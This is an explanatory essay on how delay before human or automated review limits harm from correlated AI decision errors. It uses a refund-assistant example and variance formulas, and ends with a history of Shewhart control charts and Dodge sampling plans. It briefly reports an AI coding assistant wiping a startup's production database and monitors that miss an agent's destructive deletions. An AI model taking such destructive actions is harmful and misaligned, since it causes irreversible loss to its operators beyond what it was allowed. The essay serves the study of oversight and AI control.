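# How the delay before review limits the harm from correlated AI errors

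## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and public bodies now use AI models to make routine decisions that employees used to make one at a time, such as whether to pay a claim or block a payment. Copies of a single model can do the work of a whole department. If the model applies a rule wrongly, it gets every case of that kind wrong until somebody notices and stops it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rule affects only their own cases. The damage depends on how strongly the errors are correlated and how long people take to stop them. The question is how long a defect can run before the harm exceeds a tolerable level.

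### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that settles 10,000 refund claims a day, and each wrong refusal costs a customer $50. This set-up is ordinary. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that AI agents on Amazon's customer-service platform could process refunds with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported a further extension of that product line.

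On a normal day the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of claims for various reasons, such as an unreadable receipt or an oddly worded message. These errors cost 100 customers a total of $5,000. Then an update makes the assistant count the thirty-day return window from the date of the order instead of the date of delivery, so it wrongly refuses customers who claim near the end of their window. If this affects another 600 customers a day, the update costs customers $1,250 an hour, or $30,000 a day.

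The wrong date rule is a fault, meaning a defect in a model, rule or update that produces errors for as long as it is active. Each wrong refusal is an error, meaning a single wrong decision or action. Faults and errors need different remedies. If an employee reads a complaint and refunds one customer, that corrects one error, but the fault remains active. An engineer can remove the fault by withdrawing the update, but several hundred customers will still be owed refunds.

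One small example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and that the machine had lost money by the end of the month. No single sale mattered much, but Claude kept setting prices the same way, so it repeated the error.

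### Why copies of one model err together

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause. The correlation runs from 0, where each error is independent of the others, to 1, where either all the decisions are wrong or none are.

Copies of a model share the same trained parameters and usually the same instructions, so if one copy misjudges a claim, the next usually will too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.51 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models to 529 estimation questions. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of answers from different models at 0.591. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and the thirty answers were statistically equivalent to about 1.1 independent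 ones.

These were small models, and they were tested on estimation, which is different from claims handling. The figure of 0.906 also describes the same question asked twice, whereas the refund assistant sees each claim once, so it applies only to the extent that claims resemble each other. Under the date fault they do, because 600 customers a day are in effect asking the same question.

Separate people share fewer errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work. The models are now old and forecasters are not clerks, so the comparison suggests that clerks' errors are less correlated, but is a weak guide to how much less. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test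 of how reliably models answer questions, a reviewer attributed 244 of 248 wrong human answers to the person's own mistake rather than to a flawed question or answer key. That is consistent with individual slips, but it does not show whether people slipped on the same questions. Clerks will also share an error if it comes from something they all use. A handbook with the wrong return window has a fault in the sense above, and the whole office will repeat it.

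An average error rate is a poor guide to how bad one day can be. Suppose two shops each receive 10,000 valid claims a day, worth $50 each, and both wrongly refuse 1% of them over the long run. In the first shop, the errors are independent, so it wrongly refuses about 100 claims a day, give or take ten, and a day with 150 would be extremely rare. The second shop makes no errors for 99 days, then on the hundredth a fault makes its AI assistant refuse every claim, and customers lose $500,000. Both shops' errors cost customers an average of $5,000 a day, so an auditor who looks only at the average cannot tell them apart. Hatmi (2026) argues in *The Flattening*, an essay for a risk prize at Cambridge, that whole organisations can drift towards the second pattern. Generative AI improves the average decision, but the remaining mistakes increasingly coincide, so rare losses grow.

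Average accuracy does not determine how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed humans to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

### Approval before, review after

A shop can have an employee review the assistant's decisions before or after they take effect. If review comes first, no refusal goes out until an employee has confirmed it, so an error that the employee catches does not harm the customer. But this takes labour and makes customers wait. At three minutes a claim, reviewing 10,000 claims a day takes 500 hours, more than sixty full shifts, which leaves the shop little reason to use an assistant.

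Even when people must approve everything, they may not check it all carefully. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how people come to over-trust automated outputs and how a stream of approval requests wears down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex.

With review after the action, the decision takes effect at once and somebody looks at it later. This takes less work than reviewing before the action, mainly because reviewers can check a sample. The shop's review share is the fraction of decisions it checks; at 1%, reviewers see 100 decisions a day. A sample that small gives an individual customer almost no protection, since 99 in every 100 wrong refusals are never reviewed. It is much better at catching faults. The correlation between errors that makes a fault so harmful also makes it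 easier to find, because the fault keeps recurring and a reviewer who misses one instance will soon have another chance.

The best arrangement for a decision depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, or taken in unusual circumstances. If a shop wrongly refuses a refund, it can pay the customer next week. If a coding agent deletes a live database, a case they mention, a later reviewer can repair much less of the harm.

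One way to save effort is to have a second model do the checking. How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a simple example. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept 5%, and the weaker model catches nothing that the better one misses.

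Choosing checkers from different model families did not reliably help in their tests. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when the models came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. Under another method, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes, so a more accurate checker may not be more independent.

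### From the first error to the repair

Oversight latency is the time from the first harmful error until the fault stops causing harm. It has several parts, which call for different remedies.

The delay begins when the new date rule turns away its first customer, and the shop can't respond until a bad case reaches someone who might recognise it. With a review share of 1%, spread evenly over the day, a reviewer sees one of the 600 extra refusals a day about every four hours. With a share of 0.1%, this takes about forty hours. If the shop reviews its sample only once a week, the review interval, which is the time between two scheduled reviews, matters more than the share. A fault that starts just after one review then runs for seven days and costs $210,000 before anyone checks a case.

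A reviewer can also see a bad case without recognising it. The chance that a check recognises an error is its detection probability, and it can be lower than reviewers believe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a problem. Similarly, a reviewer in the shop might confirm that the refusal quotes the policy and gets the subtraction right, but miss the error by not looking up the delivery date. If reviewers recognise half of the bad cases they see, the four hours become eight.

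Customers who complain are a second source of evidence. A California rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may get their complaints to employees a little sooner. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect a customer using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call back. But each customer may reach a different employee, so someone still has to notice that many employees have heard the same complaint.

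Even a recognised error proves little by itself, because the assistant made 100 errors a day before the update. The shop has to collect enough of them to tell a fault from the usual background, and it has to decide how many are enough. A signal that something has gone wrong when nothing has is a false alarm. A fault that is active and sets off no signal is a missed fault. For a sample of 100 decisions a day, and reviewers who recognise every error they see, the choice looks like this:

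| Errors in the day's sample that trigger an alarm | Normal days with a false alarm | Days on which the active fault triggers nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 7% |
| 8 or more | practically none | 60% |

An alarm that goes off on most normal days is useless, since staff will stop answering it. An alarm that needs eight errors to go off rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses the date fault on three days in five, at a cost of $30,000 a day. Changing the threshold can only reduce false alarms by missing more faults, or the reverse. To reduce both, the shop has to check more decisions or check them better.

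An organisation can measure how well it catches errors by planting known errors in the work it checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of American airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images and counts how many they spot.

Errors continue after the alarm until someone has read it, believed it, found the cause and switched something off. The time from alarm to stop is the response time, and it can be the longest part of the delay. In an incident at OpenAI described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the stop came 2.5 hours after that. At the refund assistant's pace, this would mean about six wrong refusals before the flag and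 more than sixty after it, so a faster detector would have prevented very few of them.

Queues make this worse, particularly where agents work faster than people can review. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff examine about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, a burst of 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, although a company would presumably review faster in an emergency.

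Response time also depends on organisational facts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what a person needs to intervene, including permission, skill, a correct understanding of the situation and an intervention that is still available. A night-shift reviewer who sees the date fault at two in the morning but lacks permission to pause the assistant will add six or seven hours to the latency without making any mistake.

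Repair comes next, which means finding the customers who were wrongly refused and paying them. The time this takes counts toward the latency only if the harm continues until they are paid. If a missing refund makes someone late with the rent, the harm continues after the engineers have removed the fault, so the latency lasts until the money arrives. The refund example uses the simpler case, in which each wrong refusal costs a fixed $50 and the latency ends when the assistant stops making them.

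### How long is too long

Suppose the shop decides that no single fault may cost its customers more than $10,000. That limit is a judgement about who bears the loss and what they would accept, which statistics can't settle, and here the shop decides while its customers bear the loss. Once the limit is set, the shop can calculate how soon a fault would reach it. The date fault costs customers $10,000 in eight hours. Reviewers who check 100 decisions a day need about fourteen hours, on average, to find the fourth error, which triggers the alarm, so the loss exceeds the limit before the response begins. To reduce the loss, the shop could check more decisions, respond faster, or let a new version handle only some of the claims at first. A fault that refused all 10,000 claims, if all were valid, would cost customers $10,000 in 29 minutes.

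## How shared errors and delay combine

The shop could calculate what the date fault cost because it knew how many claims the fault affected. But to decide how much checking to pay for, it has to plan for future faults by estimating how widely the number of errors can vary and how much harm a fault does before someone stops it. The shop can calculate both from a few inputs using standard probability. The figures for the refund assistant are illustrative.

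### The same average, a wider spread

Score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p be the chance of a 1. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The number of errors in n decisions is the sum of the scores, so its mean is np. The variance of a sum is the n separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different decisions. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and if any two decisions have correlation ρ, each pair contributes ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of errors is therefore

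np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give the same expression and mention that analysts use such models for loans that default together and storage machines that fail together.

The correlation appears in the variance but not in the mean. Suppose the refund assistant handles 10,000 claims a day and is now more accurate, wrongly refusing one claim in a thousand:

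| Correlation ρ | Mean errors a day | Standard deviation | Independent decisions with the same relative spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1 |

At ρ = 1, the assistant makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000 and gets every claim wrong on the remaining day. The last column is n divided by the bracket in the formula. Fortuna and Bertalanič used this calculation to find that thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, since 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) is 1.1.

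Even a weak correlation matters, because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. Medical statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect and use it in trials that assign whole groups of patients, such as everyone at a clinic, to a treatment. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of only 0.01 within groups of 1,000 makes the standard error about 3.3 times as large.

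Daily error counts with the same standard deviation can have different worst days. Suppose an assistant decides 10,000 claims a day, and its error rate varies from day to day following a beta distribution, a common model for an uncertain rate, with p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1. It makes no errors on about 94% of days and more than roughly 3,100 on one day in 10,000. Now suppose instead that the errors are independent on nine days in ten, and on the tenth day the decisions are either all right or all wrong. The values of p and ρ are the same, but on one day in 10,000 the assistant gets every claim wrong.

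So even a shop that knew both numbers exactly would have to guess how bad its worst day could be, and it is unlikely to know ρ. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, points out that there are too few records of losses from AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses coincide. It suggests using figures from cloud outages and faulty model releases instead.

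The difference between the average and the bad case is familiar in finance. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated customer-service agents with an expected loss of $59 each. To cover losses in 99% of cases, an agent on its own needed $2,245 in reserve. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needed $153, because good luck for some agents offset bad luck for others. When the 256 agents shared one model, each needed $782. The pattern matches the table above, but the parameters are invented, so the size of the gap may not carry over to any real company.

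Accumulation risk is the insurers' term for the risk that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates this risk as low or manageable for now because most AI deployments are narrow, but expects it to grow quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price the correlated losses that would follow a failure at a model provider.

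### What delay adds

For a fault, the relevant n is the number of decisions the assistant makes before someone stops it, which is the decision rate multiplied by the oversight latency, or λL. If the errors are independent, a longer period makes the total number of errors more predictable relative to its mean. When the period grows from one day to four, the mean rises from 10 to 40, but the standard deviation rises only from 3.2 to 6.3. If every pair of decisions in those four days has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 100 to 400, in proportion to the mean, so the longer period doesn't make the total relatively more predictable.

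The loss is still limited, because the assistant cannot make more errors than decisions. If no error costs more than s, a fault cannot cost more than sλL, whatever the correlation. For the shop, this limit is $500,000 for each day of latency. Halving the latency halves the limit, which is the main reason to shorten it when nobody can predict how large the next fault will be. Where nothing limits the latency, the loss has to be capped some other way. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* describes software contracts in which the vendor takes over its customers' liability. One fault in the model could trigger claims under all of these contracts at once, and only the cap written into them would limit the loss.

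Correlation between errors leaves expected harm unchanged only if the number of decisions is fixed. If the shop can stop the assistant, correlated errors can do less harm than independent ones, because the shop can catch a few and stop the assistant before it makes the rest.

### What one fault costs before someone stops it

Most faults do much less harm than the limit, because they affect only some decisions. For example, a fault might make the assistant wrong in 5% of claims, where p now means the error rate while the fault is active. Reviewers check a share b of decisions and recognise a wrong one with probability d when they check it, so they catch any given error with probability bd. If the shop raises an alarm after k caught errors, the assistant makes k/(bd) errors on average before the alarm. Similarly, it takes six throws of a die on average to get one six, and eighteen to get three.

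The fault then stays active for the response time τ. If the faulty version handles a share f of the decisions, it makes fλp errors a day, so it makes fλpτ more during the response. The expected harm of one fault is

s[k/(bd) + fλpτ].

Suppose the faulty version handles all 10,000 claims a day and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers check 1% of claims and recognise half of the errors they see, three caught errors raise the alarm, and the response takes two days. The assistant then makes 3/(0.01 × 0.5) = 600 errors before the alarm and 1 × 10,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 1,000 during the response. At $50 each, the 1,600 errors cost customers $80,000.

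The number of errors before the alarm does not depend on traffic or on the share of claims the fault affects. A fault that affected one claim in a thousand would take sixty days to produce the 600 errors that this one produces in just over a day, but customers would still have lost $30,000 by then. Errors during the response grow with traffic. If the shop grows to 100,000 claims a day and still checks 1% of them, the fault causes the same 600 errors before the alarm and 10,000 during the response. At that size, a better detector can prevent at most 6% of the harm.

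| Change to the shop | Errors before the alarm | Errors during the response | Expected harm | Mean latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 1,000 | $80,000 | 3.2 days |
| Check 2% of claims | 300 | 1,000 | $65,000 | 2.6 days |
| Respond in one day | 600 | 500 | $55,000 | 2.2 days |
| Give the new version 10% of claims | 600 | 100 | $35,000 | 14 days |
| Give it 10% of claims and spend all 100 daily checks on them | 60 | 100 | $8,000 | 3.2 days |
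| Ten times the traffic, still checking 1% | 600 | 10,000 | $530,000 | 2.1 days |
| Ten times the traffic, still 100 checks a day | 6,000 | 10,000 | $800,000 | 3.2 days |

Latency alone is a poor measure of harm. The same mean latency of 3.2 days can mean an expected harm of $8,000, $80,000 or $800,000, depending on how many decisions the faulty version makes in that time. The table also leaves out the cost of keeping the review share at 1%, which means paying for 1,000 checks a day instead of 100 when traffic grows tenfold. If a shop keeps the same reviewers instead, the share falls to 0.1%, and both parts of the harm grow with traffic.

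With a background error rate of 1%, these reviewers would catch one of the shop's ordinary errors every two days, so a running total of all errors would reach three in about six days even without a fault. The earlier calculation therefore applies to an alarm that counts only errors with the same cause, such as three refusals that all used the order date. An alarm that counts every error has to drop old errors from its total after a while, and then a slow fault may never trigger it.

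### Reviews on a schedule

Many organisations review in batches, perhaps once a week or once a quarter. Let T be the interval between reviews, and let d now be the chance that a scheduled review recognises an active fault. A fault can begin at any moment between two reviews, so the next one is T/2 away on average. If each review has the same independent chance of success, it takes 1/d reviews on average to find the fault, which adds 1/d − 1 further intervals. The mean wait is

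T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

The shop's 5% fault costs customers $25,000 a day, so with weekly reviews the wait alone has these consequences, before any response time:

| Chance that a review recognises the fault | Mean wait | Mean harm during the wait | Faults still active after four reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.5 days | $87,500 | none |
| 80% | 5.3 days | $131,000 | 0.2% |
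| 50% | 10.5 days | $262,500 | 6% |
| 10% | 66.5 days | $1.66 million | 66% |

Weekly reviews that catch a fault half the time take 10.5 days on average to find it, the same as perfect reviews every three weeks. Only the perfect reviews guarantee that no fault lasts longer than three weeks. An organisation that chooses its review interval without measuring d may therefore find faults much more slowly than it expects.

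A similar loss occurs wherever inspections can fail. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) studies how inspectors could find hidden groups of AI chips by their electricity use. When a training run is spread over many sites and inspections succeed half the time, inspectors need to make roughly twice as many.

Nagaraj and Lee derive a related result for automated monitors that take readings at fixed intervals. The mean delay is half an interval plus the time needed to collect enough evidence. Evidence takes longer to collect if each reading is less informative or if the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. Because the whole delay is proportional to the interval, taking readings twice as often halves it.

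### A reviewer with the same blind spot

These waits are finite only because every review offers a fresh chance of finding the fault. Two shops that both measure a detection probability of 50% can face very different waits. In one, each review has an even chance of recognising any fault, so only one fault in 1,024 survives ten reviews. In the other, reviewers always recognise half the kinds of fault and never recognise the rest, so half of all faults survive however many reviews there are, and the mean wait is infinite. Likewise, if reviewers sample decisions continuously and d is 0 for a certain fault, the number of errors before the alarm is unlimited, however many decisions they check.

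A small share of faults that reviews cannot catch can account for most of the average wait before a fault is found. Suppose each weekly review has an even chance of catching any given fault, except for 5% of faults that it can never catch, which run for a year until an outside audit finds them. The mean wait is then 28 days, compared with 10.5 if reviews had an even chance of catching every fault, and the 5% account for nearly two thirds of it. An organisation that measures its detection probability only on faults that it eventually found will leave out this 5%.

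This is a particular danger when one AI model reviews another, because capable models tend to share mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. But people can have the same problem. If the employee who wrote the wrong date rule also uses it to review refusals, every refusal will look correct.

Comparing two checkers does not reveal an error that they share. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* compared pairs of electricity meters on the same flow to measure their noise. Subtracting one reading from the other reveals errors that are independent between the meters, but errors from shared firmware or a shared clock cancel out. Similarly, an AI reviewer that agrees with the assistant on 99% of claims may be accurate, or may have the same fault as the assistant.

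More monitors of the same kind do not help much either. Nagaraj and Lee apply the variance formula to monitors instead of decisions. If the errors of N monitors have correlation r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/N times the variance of one. At r = 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60% of the original, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50%. Detection is then slow but still possible, unless none of the monitors records the relevant fact. Their example is a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but do not record what the operations act on. The count is the same whether the agent makes its deletions on a scratch copy or on the live system, so adding another monitor that counts operations would not help.

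### Steady, immediate and compounding harm

So far, each day of delay has cost the same. Other faults behave differently, although it may be impossible to tell them apart at first. Suppose three faults each do $25,000 of harm on the first day. One does the same amount every day after that, another does all its harm in its first act, and the harm from the last doubles daily:

| Fault stopped after | Steady harm | Immediate harm | Compounding harm |
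| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 days | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 4 days | $100,000 | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| 8 days | $200,000 | $25,000 | $6,375,000 |

Review after the action works most predictably when harm is steady, as it is with the refund faults. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of speed with two detectors that are both 90% accurate. One raises the alarm at the fourth of twenty steps and prevents 80% of the harmful actions that would have followed, while the other raises it at the last step and prevents none. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figures cannot tell which detector is faster.

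Steady harm can consist of irreversible acts. If an agent sends a thousand payments that nobody can recall, each loss is permanent, but a reviewer who stops it after fifty prevents the other 950. Review is useless when the first act does all of the harm, or an intolerable amount of it. Felicia and colleagues recount that in July 2025 an AI coding assistant whose actions had until then looked harmless wiped a startup's production database during a routine task. Stopping the assistant a minute later would not have prevented any of the loss.

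Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem. Suppose an agent commits a catastrophic, instantaneous act at random, once in ten years on average. The chance of one within a year is 9.5%, and in their model no number of monitors, alarm threshold or checking schedule changes it. The result assumes that nothing an operator does while the agent is running affects how likely the act is. They defend this assumption at length, but it is too strong for many real faults. If the agent first makes smaller mistakes with the same cause, an operator who notices them can switch it off in time, so the theorem applies only when there is no such warning.

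Review can prevent an immediate harm only if there is some time before the harm occurs. Sometimes there is time because the agent moves towards the harm gradually, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example of a trading agent that builds up debt and will breach its limit after 20 seconds. A monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds and reacts in another 0.05, well before the breach. With a reading every 30 seconds, the delay would be more than 17 minutes by the same calculation. In other cases the organisation has to create the time, by requiring a confirmation or by delaying settlement so that a payment becomes final a day after the agent sends it. Both measures keep an otherwise irreversible act reversible for a while, and a reviewer can stop it if detection and response together take less time than that.

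If that is impossible, the only remaining option is prevention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests either keeping AI out of settings where a few mistakes could do severe harm or having a system verify every action before it takes effect. It describes such settings as rare, with military uses among the more plausible examples.

Harm compounds when errors cause further errors, for instance when agents act on one another's mistaken outputs. Whether the chain grows depends on how many further errors each error causes on average. If the average is 0.5, the total is twice the number of original errors, and if it is 0.9, the total is ten times that number. These chains die out, so harm still grows steadily, but at a faster rate. If the average is one or more, the expected total is infinite. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing a group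 of agents into separate blocks can bring the average back below one. If each error causes 1.5 further errors, spread evenly across the group, splitting the group into two equal blocks that cannot affect each other reduces the average to 0.75.

Compounding also makes average latency misleading. Suppose harm doubles daily, as in the table, and a review at the end of each day recognises the fault with probability d. If d is 80%, the mean time to detection is 1.25 days and the expected harm is about $42,000. At 60%, the mean is 1.7 days and the expected harm is $125,000. At 50%, the mean is still only two days, but the expected harm is infinite, because the fault is half as likely to reach each further day and does twice as much harm when it does. Expected harm stays finite only if review removes faults faster than the surviving ones grow. Real harm can't double for ever. In the refund shop,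 a fault could double for only five days before the assistant ran out of claims to refuse, but that limit comes from the size of the business rather than from review.

### Expected harm and a ceiling

The $80,000 for the 5% fault is an average over many such faults. One in twenty makes more than about 1,260 errors before the third catch, and one in a hundred makes more than about 1,680. With the response included, these cost over $113,000 and $134,000 respectively. Nagaraj and Lee draw the same distinction between expected harm, which an organisation can budget for, and unexpected harm, which is the gap between the average and a high percentile. One fault in a hundred still exceeds the 99th percentile, possibly by a great deal.

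Checking more decisions lowers the average harm but does not cap the harm that can occur. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers could block dangerous actions before they took effect. They reviewed the most suspicious actions and stopped 90% of the harmful ones they reviewed. When several actions looked suspicious at once, they could not review them all. An irreversible loss still occurred in 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 times a year in a system that runs a million sessions a year.

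The limit sλL is a real ceiling only if each quantity in it has a maximum that holds even when nobody has noticed the fault. In practice, this requires:

- a maximum cost for a single error, since a $50 average is no protection against a fault that affects only expensive laptops;
- a cap on how many decisions the system can make, enforced by software that the model and its updates cannot change;
- a stop that takes effect at a fixed time or count without anyone having to recognise a problem first;
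- a stop that reaches every copy of the system and any decisions already waiting in a queue;
- harm that ends with the stop, so that no other system goes on acting on the wrong decisions.

The shop could use these to come close to guaranteeing its $10,000 limit per fault. It could let each new version issue 200 refusals, then hold every further refusal until an employee approves it. If no claim exceeds $50, the first 200 refusals cost customers at most $10,000, even if all of them are wrong. If the assistant normally refuses 10% of claims, it would reach 200 refusals in under five hours. Employees would then have 1,000 refusals a day to review, which would take fifty hours at three minutes each, compared with five hours for checking a 1% sample. The guarantee would also cover only the refusals that the assistant issues by itself. If the employees use the same wrong date rule, they will approve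 the wrong refusals that are held for approval.

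## Inspecting factory output and detecting change, 1924–1986

Factories had to deal with repeating faults long before software made decisions. A machine that slips out of adjustment makes bad parts until somebody notices. Even a well-adjusted machine makes an occasional bad part, so an inspector has to judge whether the bad parts mean that the machine is out of adjustment. Between 1924 and 1986, engineers and statisticians worked out when the evidence justifies an alarm, and then how soon after a fault begins the best possible alarm can sound.

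### When to leave a process alone

Around 1920, Western Electric, the Bell telephone system's equipment maker, noticed that correcting a machine after every deviation could make its output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). Suppose random variation with variance σ² affects each part, and after each one the operator shifts the setting to cancel that part's deviation from the target. The next part's deviation then combines its own random variation with the correction for the last part, so the variance doubles to 2σ². Leaving the machine alone would avoid this increase, but the operator would then miss a worn tool.

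The company gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, a staff physicist. In a May 1924 memo, he proposed a chart that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Hunter reproduces the memo in *The First Control Chart*.

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) distinguished chance causes from assignable ones. Chance causes are the many small influences that nobody can usefully trace, and together they produce a steady pattern of variation. An assignable cause is one that an engineer can find and remove. In the refund shop, the unreadable receipts and odd wordings behind the usual 1% of errors are chance causes, and the wrong date rule is an assignable cause.

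A control chart plots results in the order they occur, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Staff look for an assignable cause when a point falls outside the limits, and otherwise leave the process alone. Because the results are plotted in order, a single disastrous day stands out on the chart, though it can disappear in an annual total.

In one of Shewhart's examples, inspectors checked about 483 pieces of telephone apparatus a month and found 1.09% defective on average. The standard deviation of a monthly result is √(0.0109 × 0.9891/483), or about 0.47 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is 2.5%. May, at 3.0%, and October, at 2.8%, were above the limit, and the other ten months were well below it. Engineers later found at least some of the causes of the two high results. Another product also had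 a month with 3.0% defective, three items out of 99. Because inspectors checked fewer of these items, the upper limit was higher, at about 3.3%, and the month did not count as a signal.

This calculation assumes that the items fail independently. If defects within a month had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be 2.4 times as large, and about one month in nine would exceed the upper limit. Shewhart would probably not have called these false alarms, since he wanted the chart to reveal shared causes.

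### Why three standard deviations

If the plotted quantity follows a normal distribution, chance alone puts 0.27% of points outside the limits, or about one false alarm per 370 points. Shewhart argued that the limits should balance the cost of searching for trouble that does not exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that does. He reported that three standard deviations had worked in practice, but did not derive the number from theory.

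Shewhart's evidence came mostly from the telephone plant. For about thirty items, each produced in the millions every year, the average defect rate fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926 as engineers removed causes they had found using the charts. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Shewhart also acknowledged that such evidence showed engineers could find a cause when a point fell outside the limits, but not that there was nothing to find when every point fell inside.

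For that he turned to cases such as a test of a cheaper insulating material. Engineers took 204 measurements of its electrical resistance and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits, so the engineers looked for causes and removed the ones they found. In a new series every point fell within the limits, and considerable further work found no more causes to remove.

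Three-sigma limits suit rare errors less well. In the refund shop's daily sample of 100 decisions, the mean is one error and the standard deviation is also about one, so the alarm goes off at four errors. If the daily counts followed a normal distribution, they would exceed the upper limit by chance once in 740 days. The shop would instead have a false alarm about once in 54 days, because a count that averages one can rise well above its mean but cannot fall far below it. British standards adopted in 1935 handled skewed measures by setting each limit so that chance would cross it with a probability of 0.001. Shewhart kept to three standard deviations, partly because that rule can be used without knowing the shape of the distribution.

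A short history also makes false alarms more likely. Shewhart estimated that limits calculated from only a few observations might give about five false signals in 100 trials, compared with three in 1,000 when there are plenty of data. He thought the extra searches were worthwhile.

### Dodge's plan for checking a moving line

A control chart tells staff when to look for a cause, but does nothing about the bad items that leave the factory in the meantime. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan in which inspectors check more as soon as they find a defect. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works:

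1. The inspector checks every item, in the order of production, until a chosen number i in a row are good.
2. The inspector then checks only a share b of the items.
3. As soon as a checked item is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

Inspectors replace the defective items they find, so the only defective items that can reach a customer are those they didn't check. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes the plan's purpose as limiting the percentage of defective units in accepted product to a prescribed low figure. The plan only works with tests that leave items intact, because destructive tests would leave the factory with nothing to sell while every item was being checked.

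Suppose each item is defective with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. A spell of full checking lasts (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) items on average, because that is how long it takes to get i good items in a row. A spell of sampling lasts 1/(bp) items, the average wait for a checked defect. Over many such spells, the share of items that the inspector checks is

b/[b + (1 − b)qⁱ],

and the share of outgoing items that are defective is p times the share that the inspector does not check. With i = 100 and b = 10%, the results are:

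| Defective items before inspection | Share of items checked | Defective items after inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2.1% | 48% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 0.002% |

The last column rises and then falls, because good production has few defects to let through and very bad production keeps the inspector checking nearly every item. The peak, here about 1.1%, is the average outgoing quality limit. The long-run share of shipped items that are defective never exceeds this limit, whatever the value of p, so the factory can promise a quality level without knowing how often its machines produce defects.

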